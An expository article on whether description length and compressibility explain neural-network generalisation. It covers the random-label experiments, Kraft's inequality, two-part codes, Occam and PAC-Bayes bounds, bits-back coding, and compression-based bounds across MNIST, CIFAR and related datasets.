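# Description length and simplicity as predictors of neural-network generalisation, and how far they hold across datasets

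## The generalisation puzzle and the idea of description length

Generalisation is a trained model's success on examples it was not trained on. Neural networks often generalise well even when they have enough adjustable numbers, called weights, to memorise their whole training set, and researchers still dispute why. One family of explanations appeals to simplicity. On this account, many settings of the weights would fit the training data, but training tends to find one with a short description, and settings with short descriptions tend to have low error on new data. Measuring simplicity in bits predates deep learning by decades. The practice comes from information theory and from a statistical principle, minimum description length, which expresses simplicity as a number that researchers can compare with test error.

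### Fit and generalisation

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". Training a neural network as a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels in a training set. The usual method is some version of stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error on a few examples. The training error is the share of the training set that the trained network still gets wrong. What matters in use is the probability that the network mislabels a new example from the same source. Researchers cannot compute this probability directly, so they estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples they held back from training.

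The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A small gap does not mean a classifier is good. For example, a network with 60% training error and 61% test error has a gap of one percentage point but is of little use. Interpolation means fitting the training data with zero or nearly zero training error, so the gap of an interpolating network equals or nearly equals its test error.

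Classical statistics treats interpolation as a warning sign. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the stock example: through any n points there runs a polynomial of degree n−1, and such a curve typically misses new points by a wide margin, because it has followed the noise along with the pattern. The theory behind the warning, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, set it out, is about classes of models. A network architecture defines a class, namely every function that some setting of its weights produces. The capacity of the class is its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability training error and true error lie close together for every function in the class at once, and it does not matter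 which one training picks. If the capacity is large, the guarantee lapses. (The lapse of a guarantee is not a proof of failure, of course, and here the difference matters.)

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how flexible real networks are by training them on random labels. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several standard networks on the true labels, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architectures again with the same optimiser and settings. Random labels bear no relation to the pictures, so a network trained on them cannot beat guessing on the test set.

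It did not. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, that is, without extra devices such as a penalty on large weights:

| Network | Weights | Training / test accuracy, true labels | Training / test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
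| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

The Inception network fitted the training data perfectly with both true and random labels. Its generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any settings being tuned for the purpose.

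The two runs used the same architecture, number of weights, optimiser and images. Any quantity that depends only on these has the same value in both runs, so it cannot explain why the generalisation gap was 14 points in one and 90 in the other. This rules out the standard capacity measures as explanations. One of them, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well a class of functions can fit coin-flip labels, and for these networks it must be close to its maximum. An explanation has to involve the labels or the particular function that training found.

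Neither the limits of gradient descent nor regularisation seems enough to explain why these networks generalise. If gradient descent could reach only a small, simple part of the class, then, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the random labels should have been hard to fit. When Zhang and colleagues turned off regularisation, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. They also tried corrupting only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew, so the networks evidently used whatever signal remained and memorised the rest.

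"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also tested one measure of simplicity, the norm of the solution (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and found that a smaller norm did not mean a lower test error. The experiment used MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. The smallest-norm linear model that fit the transformed training data exactly had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a change to the preprocessing, the norm rose to 390 but the test error halved to 0.6%. The paper concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such large models count as simple.

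*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the puzzle is not specific to deep learning. It reproduces benign overfitting (a perfect fit to noisy data together with reasonable test error) in simple linear models. On this account, an arbitrarily flexible model class can generalise if a soft preference favours some solutions without excluding any. This explains part of the puzzle but leaves open which preference is responsible, and simplicity is the leading candidate.

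### Code lengths are probabilities

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible message. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends: a = 0, b = 10, c = 11 is an example. Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, every other codeword must start with 1, and half of the available space has gone. In general a codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^−L of the space, and the fractions cannot add up to more than one:

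$$\sum_z 2^{-L(z)} \le 1$$

This is Kraft's inequality, and its converse also holds: for any lengths that satisfy it, a prefix code exists. In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so the code wastes nothing. The terms behave exactly like probabilities. Every code therefore defines a probability distribution (one that may add up to less than one), and every distribution P defines a code with lengths

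$$L(z) = -\log_2 P(z)$$

up to rounding, which costs at most one bit for a whole message. An outcome of probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. If the data really do come from P, no other code is shorter on average.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes a sender who has images and their labels, and a receiver who has only the images. If both have the same network, which gives a probability p(y|x) to each label y for an image x, the sender can transmit all the labels in −Σ log₂ p(y|x) bits. This sum is the cross-entropy loss that standard training already minimises. Without a network, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, when there are ten classes. That comes to about 166,000 bits for the CIFAR-10 training labels and 199,000 for the MNIST training labels.

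Random labels can almost never be compressed by much, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions that are more than k bits shorter. So at most a fraction 2^−k of the strings can shrink by more than k bits, whatever the code. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. The argument holds only if the code is chosen before seeing the data, as Grünwald insists. Afterwards, anyone can assign the codeword "1" to the string that occurred, which does not show that the string has any structure.

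### The two-part code

Alice and Bob do not, in practice, start with the same trained network. Bob has no labels and cannot train one. Alice can send the model first and then the labels with its help, and this is the two-part code. For a hypothesis H and data D the total length is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The minimum description length (MDL) principle recommends the hypothesis that minimises the sum of two lengths, that of the hypothesis itself and that of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. It goes back to Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), which proposed a single criterion for choosing both the number of parameters in a time-series model and their values. A richer hypothesis takes longer to describe but usually shortens the description of the data, so MDL favours it only when the reduction exceeds the added length.

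Suppose Alice wants to send 1,000 binary labels to Bob, who already has the inputs. Sending them directly takes 1,000 bits. She also has a rule that takes 200 bits to write down and gives the right label for 95% of the inputs. She can send the rule and then tell Bob, for each input, whether the rule is right, using a code that assigns probability 0.95 to "right" and 0.05 to "wrong". Each of the 950 correct cases takes −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.074 bits, and each of the 50 errors takes −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.32 bits. Together these take about 70 + 216 = 286 bits, so the whole message takes about 486. (If Bob doesn't know the error rate beforehand, Alice can send the number of errors in ten more bits.) The rule saves more than 500 bits. The chance of such a saving on coin-flip labels is below 2^−500, so the rule has captured structure in the labels.

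Now suppose the labels are coin flips and Alice searches all 2^200 rules of that length for the one that fits them best. With so many rules to choose from, the best will be wrong on only about 24% of the labels instead of 50%. But correcting errors at that rate takes about 800 bits, and the 200 bits for the rule bring the total back to 1,000. A rule that reproduces every label must contain the labels, so it takes about 1,000 bits by itself. Both rules are wrong half the time on fresh coin flips, so training error makes them look better than they are, while the two-part total does not.

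A general-purpose programming language is the natural candidate for a description method that does not depend on Alice's choice of code for rules. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine. A string of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001 has a one-line program, while the shortest program for 10,000 coin flips will almost certainly be little more than an instruction to print them. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input, though any compressor gives an upper bound. Changing the language shifts the complexity by at most a constant (the invariance theorem), but for small samples that constant may be large enough to matter. Practical work therefore uses restricted codes, whose lengths can be calculated.

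The most obvious restricted code for a neural network, 32 bits per weight, is far too long to be useful. It describes the small Inception network in about 53 million bits, over 300 times as many as are needed to list the CIFAR-10 labels. Yet the counting argument already separates the two Inception networks in the table. The one that reproduces 50,000 random labels without error needs at least about 166,000 bits under any code, because otherwise Alice could compress the labels by sending the network. This limit does not apply to the network for the true labels, which might have a far shorter description than the 32-bit code gives.

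This use of MDL differs somewhat from Rissanen's. Grünwald and Roos (2019) note in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the classical method searches for the shortest description of the data, whereas the deep-learning version checks whether a network produced by some other procedure permits a short one. If it does, proponents of MDL expect the network to generalise.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are unpersuaded that simplicity explains generalisation. Classical theory ties generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, and they know of no theorem that does the same for a single model. In their view, the word "simplicity" is used in place of the missing proof. That seems too strong, because the Occam bound, which limits test error by training error plus a term that grows with description length, applies to single models. But the bound holds only relative to a code chosen before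 seeing the data, and part of their complaint is that nothing in a learning problem determines which code to choose. The explanation also requires the labels in real tasks to have short descriptions under that code, and random labels almost never do.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that description length "predicts generalisation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

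Predicting generalisation can mean giving a guaranteed upper bound on test error. For example, a bound might state that, given the training error and the description length, the test error is at most 20% with 95% probability. Such a bound may be true but far above the actual error, and it is vacuous if it permits every possible test error.

Predicting generalisation can mean correctly ranking networks trained on one dataset. A researcher trains many networks on, for example, CIFAR-10, varying the depth, width or optimiser, and checks whether those with shorter descriptions make fewer test errors. Only the order matters, so a measure that is wrong by a factor of a thousand for every network can still rank them perfectly.

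Predicting generalisation can also mean ordering datasets correctly by difficulty. The training recipe stays fixed while the task changes, and the measure should be larger for datasets with higher test error.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list seven requirements for a generalisation bound. These include that it be rigorous, not too far from the true error, sensitive to architecture, and scale correctly with data complexity and training-set size. They report that their own best bound meets four of the seven: data complexity, training-set size, architecture and closeness to the true error.

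The number of weights fails as a measure in each sense. Capacity bounds that grow with it are vacuous for networks of this size. By this measure, the fully connected network with three hidden layers is the most complex of the four in the table. That network does beat the smallest one, but the Inception network has only 5% fewer weights and its test accuracy is 33 points higher. The number of weights also doesn't depend on the data, so it is the same for true and random labels.

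Comparisons across datasets rely heavily on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two related datasets. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST (70,000 greyscale images, ten classes) but shows items of clothing, which networks find harder to tell apart than digits. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, with only 500 training images for each. Sending its training labels directly takes about 332,000 bits, twice as many as for CIFAR-10. The labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both take about 199,000 bits, so a measure that ranks these two correctly by difficulty must reflect how the labels depend on the images.

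## How a short description limits test error

According to the Occam bound, a classifier that does well on its training data and has a short description will probably do nearly as well on new data, provided the code for the descriptions was chosen without seeing the training data. The name goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), in which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is enough for efficient learning, as Leslie Valiant had formally defined it in 1984. The proof of the bound needs only Kraft's inequality and a fact about coin tosses.

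### One classifier, chosen in advance

Write E(h) for the probability that a classifier h mislabels a new example, which is the quantity a test error estimates, and Ê(h) for its training error. Suppose that someone picks h before drawing the m training examples. Each example then works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability E(h), and Ê(h) is the share of wrong tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that share falls short of E(h) by t or more:

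$$P\big(E(h) \ge \hat E(h) + t\big) \le e^{-2mt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). With m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is half a percentage point.

A held-out test set relies on the same reasoning. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images play no part in training, so with 95% confidence a network's true error is at most 1.2 points above its error on them, however many weights it has. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urges researchers to report error this way, preferably with exact binomial probabilities. For 38 mistakes on 100 examples and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding approximation gives a range of 26% to 50% and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. A bound computed from the training data usually measures error less precisely than a test set does, but it contains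 the description length, so it might help to explain why the error is low.

The coin-toss argument fails on training data because training picks h to fit those examples. The best of Alice's 2^200 rules got only 24% of her coin-flip labels wrong, but it would get about half of any new ones wrong.

### Sharing out the failure probability

The remedy is to give every classifier its own margin and make all the margins hold at once, so that it doesn't matter which classifier training picks. Fix a prefix code before seeing the data, and let L(h) be the length in bits of the codeword for h. Allow h a failure probability of δ·2^−L(h) instead of the whole of δ. Setting Hoeffding's e^(−2mt²) equal to this smaller number gives h a somewhat wider margin. The chance that any classifier at all breaks its margin is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is δ·Σ2^−L(h), and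 Kraft's inequality keeps that sum at or below δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, for every h in the code,

$$E(h) \le \hat E(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A description of 10,000 bits, about 1.2 kilobytes, gets a share of δ with more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. Yet with m = 60,000, the size of MNIST's training set, the margin grows only from half a percentage point to 24 points. The margin grows so little because the share enters it through a logarithm, so halving a classifier's share of δ adds just ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator.

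The optimiser doesn't appear in the derivation, so *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives a simple recipe: train a network by any method, measure its training error, store the network as a file and put the file size into the formula. The code need not suit the solutions that the training procedure tends to find, since a bad match only loosens the bound. Files do not form a prefix code on their own, but *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits are always enough to turn an L-bit description into a prefix-free one, which adds about 28 bits to a 10,000-bit file.

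The description language must, however, be fixed before the sample is drawn. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a language that gives one hypothesis 3 bits and its rival 100,000, when a different language would favour the rival. Either language yields a valid bound if chosen in advance. They describe choosing a language as a weak form of committing to a hypothesis, with the commitment spread over many hypotheses. Assigning a one-bit codeword after training to the Inception network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels would give a "bound" of 0.6% on the test error of a network that is wrong 90% of the time.

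### When the training error is zero

Interpolating networks allow a sharper result. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, write out the standard proof. A classifier with true error p gets all m examples right with probability (1−p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). Setting e^(−pm) equal to the share δ·2^−L(h) and applying the union bound as before shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every h with no training errors satisfies

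$$E(h) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For 10,000 bits and 60,000 examples, this bound gives 11.6%, about half the 24 points from the square-root form. It also shrinks faster with more data. Four times as many examples would cut it to 2.9%, but would cut the square-root form only to 12 points. This is because scores fluctuate less when the true error is near zero, which Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account.

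Langford's tutorial also has a formula that covers zero and non-zero training error together. It measures the distance between a training error q and a true error p, with p above q, by the relative entropy

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The corresponding Occam bound limits this distance to (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. For q = 0 the distance is −ln(1−p), so the formula then gives the zero-error bound without the approximation e^(−pm). These are the resulting limits on true error for 60,000 examples at 95% confidence:

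| Description length | Training error | Square-root form | Relative-entropy form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 bits | 5% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 bits | 0% | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 bits | 5% | 29.0% | 22.2% |
| 100,000 bits | 0% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 100,000 bits | 5% | 81.0% | 75.6% |

Langford proves that nobody can improve the Occam bound without adding further information.

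### Bits per training example

Apart from the small term in δ, the zero-error bound is 0.69 times L/m, the description length in bits per training example. The bound reaches 100% at about 1.44 bits per example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes.

Storing every weight at 32 bits takes far more than the roughly 72,000 bits at which the limit reaches 100%. A classifier with d weights of b bits each has a description of b·d bits, as McAllester (2013) notes in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*. For the small Inception network, that is 53 million bits, which gives a limit of 732, or 73,200%. (The exact version always stays below 100%, but here only by about e^−732.) Lower precision alone would not be enough, since the smallest network in the random-label experiment has 1,209,866 weights, and even at one bit each the limit would be about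 1,700%. To get under 72,000 bits, the Inception network would need a code that averages one bit for every 23 weights. Codes this short do exist for some trained networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a compression bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 error for a network with millions of weights.

The network that memorised random labels almost certainly needs a code of about log₂ 10 bits per example or more. With L/m = log₂ 10, the exact form of the zero-error bound gives 1 − 1/10, or 90%, which is the true error of any classifier on random ten-way labels. Unlike the standard capacity measures, the Occam bound can therefore take different values for two networks with the same architecture.

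### PAC-Bayes: from one network to a distribution

The Occam bound charges for naming one exact setting of the weights, although many nearby settings may work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by describing a distribution over settings instead. Any code defines a distribution over classifiers, and PAC-Bayes starts from such a distribution, the prior P, chosen before seeing the data. After training, the researcher chooses a second distribution Q, usually concentrated on classifiers that fit. The price of Q is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P,

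$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

which is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates where P put little weight. A common form of the bound holds, with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once:

$$E(Q) \le \hat E(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here E(Q) is the average true error of classifiers drawn at random from Q, and Ê(Q) is their average training error. McAllester introduced the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s.

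If Q puts all its weight on one classifier, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which equals L(h) ln 2, and the PAC-Bayes bound reduces almost exactly to the Occam bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) works out the difference, which comes from an extra term, ln(2√m). With 60,000 examples this term is about nine bits and has little effect, but with 100 examples it can add nearly three percentage points to the bound on test error for a classifier with no training errors.

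McAllester's tutorial works through a case with continuous weights. The prior draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is the same distribution centred on the trained weights. The divergence is then half the sum of the squared weights, which is only about 10,000 bits for a million weights of typical size 0.12. But Q adds noise of size 1 to those weights, which would probably ruin a real network. Narrower noise preserves the network but increases the divergence. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is at least 5.9 bits per weight, even if the trained values are close to zero, and with a million weights the bound becomes vacuous again. A PAC-Bayes bound is therefore good only if the network tolerates a lot of noise or the prior already resembles the trained network.

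### The bits-back argument

The bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp applied to neural networks in 1993, explains why the divergence is a valid code length. It shows how a vague description can take fewer bits than an exact one, even though Alice must still send Bob a particular network.

Suppose that Alice and Bob have agreed on a list of 2^1000 weight settings, all equally likely under the prior, and that 2^900 of them reproduce all the training labels. Naming any one setting takes 1,000 bits, but Alice can use her choice among the 2^900 to encode 900 bits of an unrelated message. Bob receives the setting and uses it to decode the labels. He can then work out which 2^900 settings fit those labels and recover the message from Alice's choice among them. Since 900 of the 1,000 bits Alice sent also carried the unrelated message, the net description length of the network is 100 bits.

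In the general case, Alice uses log₂(1/P(h)) bits to send the setting h she draws from Q and recovers log₂(1/Q(h)) bits. The average difference is the divergence KL(Q‖P) in bits. She recovers more bits when there are more good settings. In the example, a random draw from the prior fits the labels with probability 2^−100, and the net length of 100 bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a PAC-Bayes bound that is based on this probability and doesn't involve a weight file.

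Ordinary training also uses random bits, such as the seeds that determine the order of the examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to them. Bob, who knows the training procedure, can recover the random choices from the finished weights and the labels, so those choices don't count towards the description length. If Alice fixes the seed, there are no random bits to subtract. Subtracting them also limits what the bound covers, since a PAC-Bayes bound with a spread-out Q applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q and not to any one of them.

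### A one-way guarantee

A network with a short description and a low training error has, with high probability, a low true error, but nothing about the true error follows from a long description. For example, the Inception network trained on true labels has a vacuous bound at 32 bits per weight, yet its test error is about 14%. Either the network has a shorter description than the 32-bit code gives, or it generalises for some reason that description length doesn't capture. The guarantee covers the worst possible data source, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note of classical capacity bounds, and real sources may be easier.

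Nor does the proof depend on short descriptions being simple in any everyday sense. Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), argues that it works only because short descriptions are few. Number all possible rules and keep only those whose serial number is n^(n^n) for some prime n up to the sample size. For n = 11, just writing down the serial number takes nearly a trillion bits. But with 60,000 examples the list contains only about 6,000 rules, so a code made for the list can name each in 13 bits. If one of them fits all the data, its true error is below 0.02% with 95% confidence. The mathematics is right, and it makes the Occam bound a theorem about committing in advance to a small set. (Whether it can still support an appeal to the simplicity of single models is a matter of dispute.)

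The Occam bound applies to a short classifier that fits the data if training finds one, but it does not guarantee that one exists. An arbitrary list of rules is unlikely to contain one that fits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, see this as the practical reason to order rules by length. A learner who knows nothing about the target can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until something fits, whereas a learner with an arbitrary list needs to know beforehand that it contains a good rule. If the true rule has a k-bit description, the shortest fitting classifier has at most k bits. A 10,000-bit rule would then need about 690,000 examples for a guarantee of at most 1% error. The theorem does not establish that the true rule has such a description, so this has to be assumed.

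Board and Pitt showed a partial converse in 1990. For many classes of rules, if an efficient learning method exists, then so does one that works by finding short hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, removed a restriction from their result. A rule in the class plus a finite list of corrections must still be a rule in the class. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that this converse does not make the short-hypothesis method better than other methods.

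The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues' study of recursive language models compared models that read the whole record of a calculation with models that see only the current subproblem. With enough training data, both did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, but the accuracy of the models that read everything collapsed on calculations only modestly longer than those. Their explanation is that the shortest rule fitting the training records can be a shortcut, such as copying a number that happens to equal the answer.

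The complexity term shrinks as the sample size m grows only if the description grows more slowly than m. Blumer and colleagues' definition of an Occam algorithm therefore lets the length of the hypothesis grow only as m^α, for some α below 1. If α is one half, four times the data doubles the description and halves the number of bits per example, so the 11.6% limit falls to about 5.8%. A network that memorises random ten-way labels cannot meet this condition, because each additional label adds 3.32 bits to the description, and the limit stays at 90% however large the dataset becomes.

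## Measuring description length by compressing the weights

The Occam bound holds for any code fixed in advance, but it is vacuous if the code needs too many bits to describe the trained network. Researchers therefore look for ways to encode trained networks in fewer bits. Each method gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, since a better code may exist.

Storing every weight as a 32-bit number is the baseline. Blier and Ollivier calculated that a network with 92.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 takes more than 428 million bits in this format, about 2,500 times as many as a plain list of the training labels.

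### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, showed that weight decay, a standard method that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, is already a crude two-part code. Suppose a sender and receiver agree beforehand that the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed spread. The code length of a weight is then a constant plus a term proportional to its square, so minimising the total length amounts to training with weight decay. The constant covers sending every weight to the same fine precision, which is wasteful if the network would work as well with rough values.

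Their alternative gives each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Alice sends a value drawn from this distribution, and its net cost follows from the bits-back argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990. If the agreed prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the net cost of a weight in bits is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\ln\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2-1}{2}\right]$$

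A weight with mean 0.5 takes about 2.8 bits to send at σ = 0.1 and 6.1 bits at σ = 0.01, so each extra decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 bits. Training adjusts both the means and the standard deviations. More noise reduces the bits needed to send a weight, but it increases the network's errors and so the bits needed to correct them. The method therefore saves the most bits on weights that can move without much effect on the loss, which is the idea behind flatness.

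Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. Their network had 521 weights but only 105 training cases, and they tested it on another 420. They reported relative error, the squared error on the test set divided by the error from always guessing the mean, so 1 is no better than that guess. With no penalty on the weights, the relative error was 0.967. Weight decay with a carefully chosen coefficient reduced it to 0.317, and noisy weights reduced it to 0.286. This is a small gain over weight decay on a single task, and they called the results preliminary.

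The network with the shortest total description had all its weights except one equal and always predicted the mean, with a relative error of about 1.0. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights. They avoided this solution by counting only 5% of the weights' description length at first and raising the share to 100% in stages, so their good result depended on how they trained the network as well as on the objective. They also let the prior, a mixture of five normal distributions, adapt to the trained weights and didn't count the bits needed to send its parameters. An Occam bound would have to include those bits.

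### Pruning and quantisation

Engineers have other ways to shrink networks to fit on small devices. Pruning deletes the weights that matter least, and quantisation rounds the rest to a few shared values. Alice then sends the positions of the surviving weights, the list of shared values, and an index into that list for each survivor. If 1.2% of the weights survive, naming their positions takes about 8 bits per survivor, compared with 4 bits to choose among 16 shared values.

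Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed trained networks with off-the-shelf methods of this kind and put the resulting size into a PAC-Bayes bound. They shortened the effective description further by allowing for the noise that the compressed weights could tolerate. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, list the resulting bounds as 46% for MNIST, 96.5% for ImageNet and 100% for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure was the first non-vacuous bound at that scale, but it is only a little below the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes. (Dziugaite and Roy had reached 16.1% in 2017 by a different route, on a version of MNIST with only two classes.)

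### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues avoided having to encode weight positions by restricting training from the start. They built on a 2018 finding by Li and colleagues that a network can often learn a task even when its weights can move only within a randomly chosen low-dimensional subspace.

1. Generate the initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix P from a seed that Bob also has. If the network has D weights, P has D rows and d columns, with d much smaller than D.
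2. Train only d numbers, the coordinates w, and compute the weights of the network as θ = θ₀ + Pw.
3. Round each coordinate to one of a few shared values, and continue training so that the coordinates and the shared values adapt to the rounding.
4. Encode the rounded coordinates with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on the more common values.
5. Measure the training error of the rounded network and put it into a PAC-Bayes bound together with the code length.

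They repeat this for several values of d, several numbers of shared values and several learning rates, and keep the combination with the lowest bound. Naming the winning combination takes a few extra bits, and including those bits keeps the bound valid. With L shared values, the code length is at most

$$\lceil d\,H(p)\rceil + L\,(16 + \lceil \log_2 d\rceil) + 2$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the shared values, roughly the average number of bits needed to name one. The middle term pays for the list of values and their frequencies. For CIFAR-10 the best combination had 3,500 coordinates and 7 shared values. Naming one of seven values takes at most 2.81 bits, so the whole code takes at most about 10,000 bits.

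The table shows the limits on test error that Lotfi and colleagues obtained at 95% confidence. For the last two columns, they pruned the network instead of restricting it to a subspace and kept the other steps the same. One kilobyte (KB) is 8,192 bits. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Subspace dimension | Code length | Error bound | Code length with pruning | Error bound with pruning |
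|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% |
| SVHN | 3,500 | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 4.3 KB | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 57.8 KB | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% |

The bound for ImageNet was 93.5%. These were the tightest bounds of their kind in 2022, and the first non-vacuous ones for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a data-independent prior.

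The subspace bounds rise with task difficulty, but the code lengths alone do so less reliably. CIFAR-10 has a slightly shorter code than SVHN, although it is harder. With pruning, MNIST has a longer code than Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10 has a longer code than CIFAR-100, even though the first dataset in each pair is easier. The datasets are also hard to compare directly because Lotfi and colleagues used one architecture for MNIST, another for Fashion-MNIST, and a third for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

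### Shuffled labels and shuffled pixels

The most persuasive result comes from a single dataset, CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights, on the original dataset and two damaged versions. When they shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every subspace dimension. The networks could not fit the labels in a small subspace, and in one large enough to fit them, the code was longer than the list of labels, as the counting argument implies for nearly all random labels.

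Shuffling the pixels instead kept the relationship between images and labels but destroyed the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on. The convolutional network became much harder to compress, and its bound became worse than that of the fully connected network. The fully connected network does not use the arrangement of the pixels, so shuffling did not affect it. Similarly, a network built to treat rotated images alike had a better bound than an ordinary network on rotated MNIST, but not on upright MNIST.

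Description length, unlike the number of weights, thus reflects how well the architecture suits the data. It is a worse guide to how networks of different sizes generalise. When Lotfi and colleagues widened their small convolutional network in steps, its compressed size rose gradually, so the bound loosened, although wider networks usually generalise better. The lowest CIFAR-10 bound is for a barely overparameterised network, with only slightly more weights than there are training images. The best bound for ResNet-18, a larger standard network, was 74.7%.

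Minimising the total length of the two-part code (MDL) selected larger networks than minimising the Occam bound did. Both use the same code length for the model but weigh it differently against the errors. The shortest two-part code for the CIFAR-10 labels, including the model, took 8.6 KB, compared with 20.3 KB for a plain list of the labels.

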